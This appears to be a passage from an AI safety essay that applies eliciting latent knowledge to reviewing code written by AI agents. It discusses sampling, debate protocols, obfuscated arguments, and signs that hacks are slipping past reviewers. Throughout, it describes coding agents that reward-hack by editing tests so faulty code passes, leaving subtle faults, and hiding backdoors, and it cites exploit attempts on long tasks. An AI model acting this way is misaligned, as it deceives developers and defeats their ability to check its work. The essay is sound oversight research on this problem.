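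Reading a sample of the changes shows developers roughly how common hacks are and gives them more reliable labels than a hurried reviewer's. Training on those labels favours an honest reporter over one that predicts what the hurried reviewer would say. In this sense, sampling can solve the problem of a backlog, but it leaves the hacks in the unread changes. If a single bad change could be disastrous, a 10% sample isn't enough, because it would miss that change nine times out of ten.

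*A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) examines a project with unread code. Nobody realistically had enough attention to review all of the source, so the researchers interviewed the operator and studied the project's records to learn where human control remained.

Some faults seem impossible to find by reading the diff, because it contains no trace of them. *Groundability, Not Scale Alone* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes another change to Django. One of Django's settings should have accepted only the values True and False. The agent added a test and a check that rejected any value not equal to True or False. But Python treats 1 as equal to True, so the program still accepted 1. The new check looks sensible, and nothing in the diff draws attention to the case the agent missed.

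Guo and colleagues gave an 8-billion-parameter model nine changes in which an agent had omitted something necessary. The model saw only the diffs and accepted all nine. In a separate experiment, the researchers removed one branch of logic from each of 15 correct changes. The same model caught 7% of these omissions, but it caught all of them when the researchers told it what was missing.

Guo and colleagues also gave six reviewing models the results of each project's official tests. Two of the models correctly judged all 122 changes in a fresh set. The official results largely reveal the answer, so the researchers treat this as an upper limit. When they replaced those results with checks a developer could produce, their system caught 76% of the faulty changes but also rejected 66% of the good ones.

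A disputed question is "groundable" if an independent check can answer it, and this is a better guide to how hard a case is than whether the fault is visible. The omission in Django is invisible in the diff, but anyone can settle the question by entering the number 1. It would be as hard as the camera case only if no practical check could settle it. Larger reviewing models didn't consistently do better, which suggests that a stronger reviewer can't always replace the right check.

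Developers can also make code easier to read. Winninger (2026), in *Steerability via constraints*, hid 11 backdoors in a Python codebase and asked a small model to find them. It found 54.5% (equivalent to six) in ordinary code without tools, and 90.9% (equivalent to ten) when the codebase followed strict conventions and the model had a small program for consulting the documentation. The model stayed the same, so the improvement came from the code and the tools, though the percentages are rough with so few backdoors.

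Cheaper reviewers would help with a backlog. *The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that agents can serve every purpose of code review at lower cost than people, and that human approval of AI-written code tends to become a formality. If that is right, companies could soon have AI review all their code. They would still need a way to find out what the AI reviewers miss, and they would learn nothing about facts that no reader could establish.

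### Do the two merge as codebases grow?

A critic could object that this distinction disappears under the cost condition. If checking a program costs far more than writing it, developers can't afford the check, so it makes no practical difference whether an unlimited budget would have revealed the fault. A fault in a million lines of code that nobody can afford to understand would then be as well hidden as tampering that relies on unknown physics.

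An invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose a program consists of separate parts, each of which costs 100 units of computation to write and 5 to check. Reviewers must also check that every pair of parts works together, at 0.1 units a pair. Checking the pairs is cheap at first, but the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of parts:

| Parts | Cost of writing | Cost of checking the parts | Cost of checking the pairs | Checking as a share of writing |
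|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 50 | 4.5 | 5% |
| 100 | 10,000 | 500 | 495 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 100,000 | 5,000 | 49,950 | 55% |

A developer who could spend an extra 10% on checking could check enough with 100 parts but not with 1,000. Real programs are usually easier to check, because most of their parts never interact and developers can restrict which ones do. But some faults involve three or more parts, and there are far more combinations of three than pairs.

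Zhao and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for the failures they saw in large programs. As a program grows, its internal connections and shared assumptions multiply faster than the tests of its separate features. The largest gap between visible and held-out pass rates was 21 percentage points for reference programs shorter than 10,000 lines and 100 points for those longer than 25,000. Since most of these failures weren't deliberate, they mainly show that large programs are hard to check.

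Unread code can also become harder to read. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* cites an experiment in which coding agents helped people complete a task but left them with a poorer understanding of the code. Most of the advantage disappeared when the same people had to extend the program without an agent. A company that doesn't read its code for years may end up with no employees who know what the parts are supposed to do.

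The objection is still too broad, because developers who want to train an honest reporter don't need to check every program. If 10,000 labelled cases were enough, they could put a lot of effort into labelling those and then use the reporter on millions of others. The number of changes agents produce therefore matters less than how hard it is to settle one question about one change. An endless supply of small, separate programs would create a huge backlog, but none of the cases would be ELK-hard if reviewers could settle any one they picked.

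The objection holds where answering a single question requires understanding the whole codebase. If that takes more work than the developer can do even once, checking a sample doesn't help. Sampling can also hide the problem, because reviewers may finish the simple cases and abandon the difficult ones. The developer, like the owner of the vault, would then have a training set that contains only cases people could understand.

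### Dividing the review into parts

If nobody can understand the whole program, reviewers might divide it up. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates one way to do this, using large code changes. One AI writes the change and a second AI looks for flaws in it. The second might claim that a function gives the wrong result on a certain input. The first defends each step until they disagree only about which version of a library the finished product uses. A person can check that fact without reading the rest of the change.

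This can work even when the fault lies in how two parts interact. Suppose one part of a program records prices in cents and another reads them as dollars. Each part matches its own description, so two reviewers who each read one part could both approve what they read. An AI critic that notices the mismatch only has to show the judge one line from each part.

A coding case becomes much harder if the critic can't locate the mismatch. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this the obfuscated arguments problem. A dishonest debater divides a simple question into many difficult claims, at least one of which is false. Its opponent may know that a flaw exists but be unable to find it. The problem arose in earlier debate experiments as well as in theory.

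Suppose an agent defends its program with 1,000 claims about separate parts, and each claim independently has a 99.9% chance of being true. The chance that all are true is 0.999^1000, or about 37%, so the program probably has a fault. But a critic who examines ten claims at random has only about a 1% chance of finding a false one. If the rules require the critic to point out the fault, the agent usually wins.

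Brown-Cohen and colleagues reverse that burden. Under their rules, a prover divides its argument into claims and an estimator assigns each claim a probability. The prover must then pick a probability it thinks is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low. If neither side can find a flaw, the estimator wins and the judge doesn't accept the prover's argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover with a comparable amount of computation.

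However, the judge may also reject good programs. If all 1,000 claims are true but the estimator gives each a probability of 99.9%, the combined probability is again only 37%, even though 99.9% is a reasonable estimate for each claim. The method therefore works only for arguments that are "stable", meaning that small changes in these probabilities don't overturn the conclusion. A prover could make its argument more stable by supplying overlapping tests, so that no single test is decisive.

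Dividing the review can therefore protect a developer from accepting code with a fault that nobody can locate. These are mathematical guarantees under stated assumptions, and they don't show how often large programs have stable arguments in their favour. They also don't let the vault's owner learn whether the diamond is there. Christiano and colleagues consider debate as a way to train AI assistants and conclude that it would not solve ELK in the worst case, even if it worked as intended.

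### Four cases

The conditions give different results for different kinds of code:

| Case | Is there a clear fact? | Does the model's behaviour depend on it? | Is it beyond any affordable check? | Do developers lack labels that reward honesty? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An edited test | Yes | Usually | No | No |
| A subtle fault spread over a million lines | Usually | Only if the agent planned or noticed it | Sometimes | Only if nobody can confirm a true report |
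| Code that trains another model | For specific questions | Yes for the trained model, perhaps not for the agent | Often | Mostly |
| Scientific code whose right answer nobody knows | Sometimes | Often unclear | Until someone can do the experiment | Until experiments provide them |

The edited test is the easiest case to classify. If an agent changes a test so that 2, 1 counts as sorted, the agent very probably knows what it did. But a reviewer can also see what it did by reading one line, and developers can collect as many correct labels as they need.

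A fault spread over a million lines of code may take months to find, but if the agent names an input that triggers it, developers can confirm it with a single run. They can reward the agent for naming such inputs. An agent that only predicted what reviewers would find could not earn this reward for faults the reviewers would miss.

An agent's denial that its code has a fault is still hard to interpret, and some faults have no short demonstration. A program might favour one group of customers so slightly that the difference appears only over millions of decisions, or be open to an attack that depends on mathematics only the agent has worked out. Source code can also look clean when the running program has a fault. Faults like these could be as hard as the camera case if the agent knows about them, but a program's size alone doesn't make its faults that hard.

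Code that trains another model comes closer to the vault. In simplified form, an agent might make this change to a program that trains a model to assess loan applications:

```
- train on all past applications
+ train on past applications with no missing information
```

Anyone can read the change, and it sounds reasonable, but its effect is in the trained model, which may contain billions of numbers. If most of the incomplete applications came from people without a permanent address, the model might treat those people badly. A reviewer who thinks of this can test for it. Cases are harder when the model behaves unusually under conditions that no reviewer thinks to try.

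Researchers have only begun to work out a network's behaviour from its weights. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes one of the center's best results, an algorithm for estimating the average output of a simple kind of neural network over random inputs. The algorithm is more efficient than running the network on many samples. This is progress, but an average reveals little about how a model treats one unusual application.

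How much better such methods can get is an open question. The Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* discusses whether two different processes could produce the same result but be practically impossible to tell apart. It gives reasons to think this is possible in theory, but accepts that a contrived example might interest only theorists. According to the center's account of the prize, many experts think a program can be scrambled so that it still works but people can learn nothing from its text. A company can refuse to merge scrambled source code, but it can't refuse a neural network on the same grounds, because nobody can read the numbers in an ordinary network either.

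Getting labels to train a detector is a further difficulty. Developers can plant hidden behaviour in a model and train a detector to find it, and some detectors do this very well. But a detector could find every trick that people thought to plant and still miss one that they wouldn't think of. Developers may also have to question the trained model instead of the agent that built it, as with the fraud detector that relied on number formats.

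It is easy to confuse whether scientific code is correct with whether its predictions are true. Suppose an agent writes a program that predicts how strongly a new drug will attach to a protein. A reviewer can check whether the program solves its equations correctly, but nobody may know whether the prediction is true until a laboratory tests the drug.

The agent may not know the answer either. Christiano and colleagues mention that neither the AI nor the person might be able to read an encrypted message, and in that case the AI isn't failing to report something it knows. Scientific code becomes as hard as the camera case only if the model has learned something that makes its predictions reliable, or knows that they are unreliable, and people can't establish this themselves. Their AlphaFold example is such a case, because a model could predict protein structures far better than people can explain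 them.

Some scientific questions also lack a clear factual answer. Christiano and colleagues imagine people who attribute flu to "miasma", or bad air, and ask an AI that knows about viruses whether miasma was present. The idea may be too vague for there to be a right answer. The same may be true when a scientist asks whether a simulation is "realistic". Whether a certain drug will attach to a certain protein is a much clearer question. An experiment can often settle it, which gives developers a label that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the code.

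### Signs that the line is being crossed

A company could look for unreadable code by giving reviewers much more time. It would choose some changes at random and have one group spend an hour on each and another group spend ten. If the second group found many more hacks, the main problem would be a lack of attention. If it found no more, but the same changes later failed in ways that traced back to hacks, then *q* would be low and hiring more reviewers wouldn't help.

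Recording how each hack was first found would also help. Today reviewers, monitors and tests find most of the hacks that researchers describe. If a growing share were found only because a product failed months later, or because the agent reported them, that would be a warning. In experiments by Guo and colleagues, agents' own reports revealed 19 of 24 omissions that the researchers had introduced. Reports can therefore be useful, but these were not ELK-hard cases, because a suitable check could reveal the same kind of fault.

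If reviewers still find, say, 90% of the faults that colleagues plant but increasingly miss the agents' own hacks, the agents may be using tricks that the colleagues wouldn't think of.

Approval rates can't reveal any of this. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that a diff that is easy to approve can look much like a verified one. Developers' worries are only a little more informative. *Hedwig* (2026) reports a survey of 21 experienced users of coding agents, in which 13 were concerned about subtle bugs that pass review and 12 about losing their own understanding of the codebase. These are the right things to worry about, but the survey doesn't measure how often either one happens.

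Hacks might also become harder to read as they get longer. *SWE-Marathon* (2026), a set of very long programming tasks, reports that several attempted exploits took more than 30 or 40 steps. Attempts used only 5% to 45% as much text as honest work on the same task, so agents had good reason to try them. Audits found attempts on 15 of 20 tasks, but no run earned a reward through an exploit. On these tasks, at least, the longer hacks were still readable.

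All of these signs can mislead. A failure that surprises everyone may be an ordinary bug that the agent didn't know about either, so investigators would need to check the agent's logs for evidence that it knew. A report from the agent is better evidence that it knew about a fault, if someone can confirm the report. If a fault never causes a visible failure and the agent never mentions it, none of these measurements will change.
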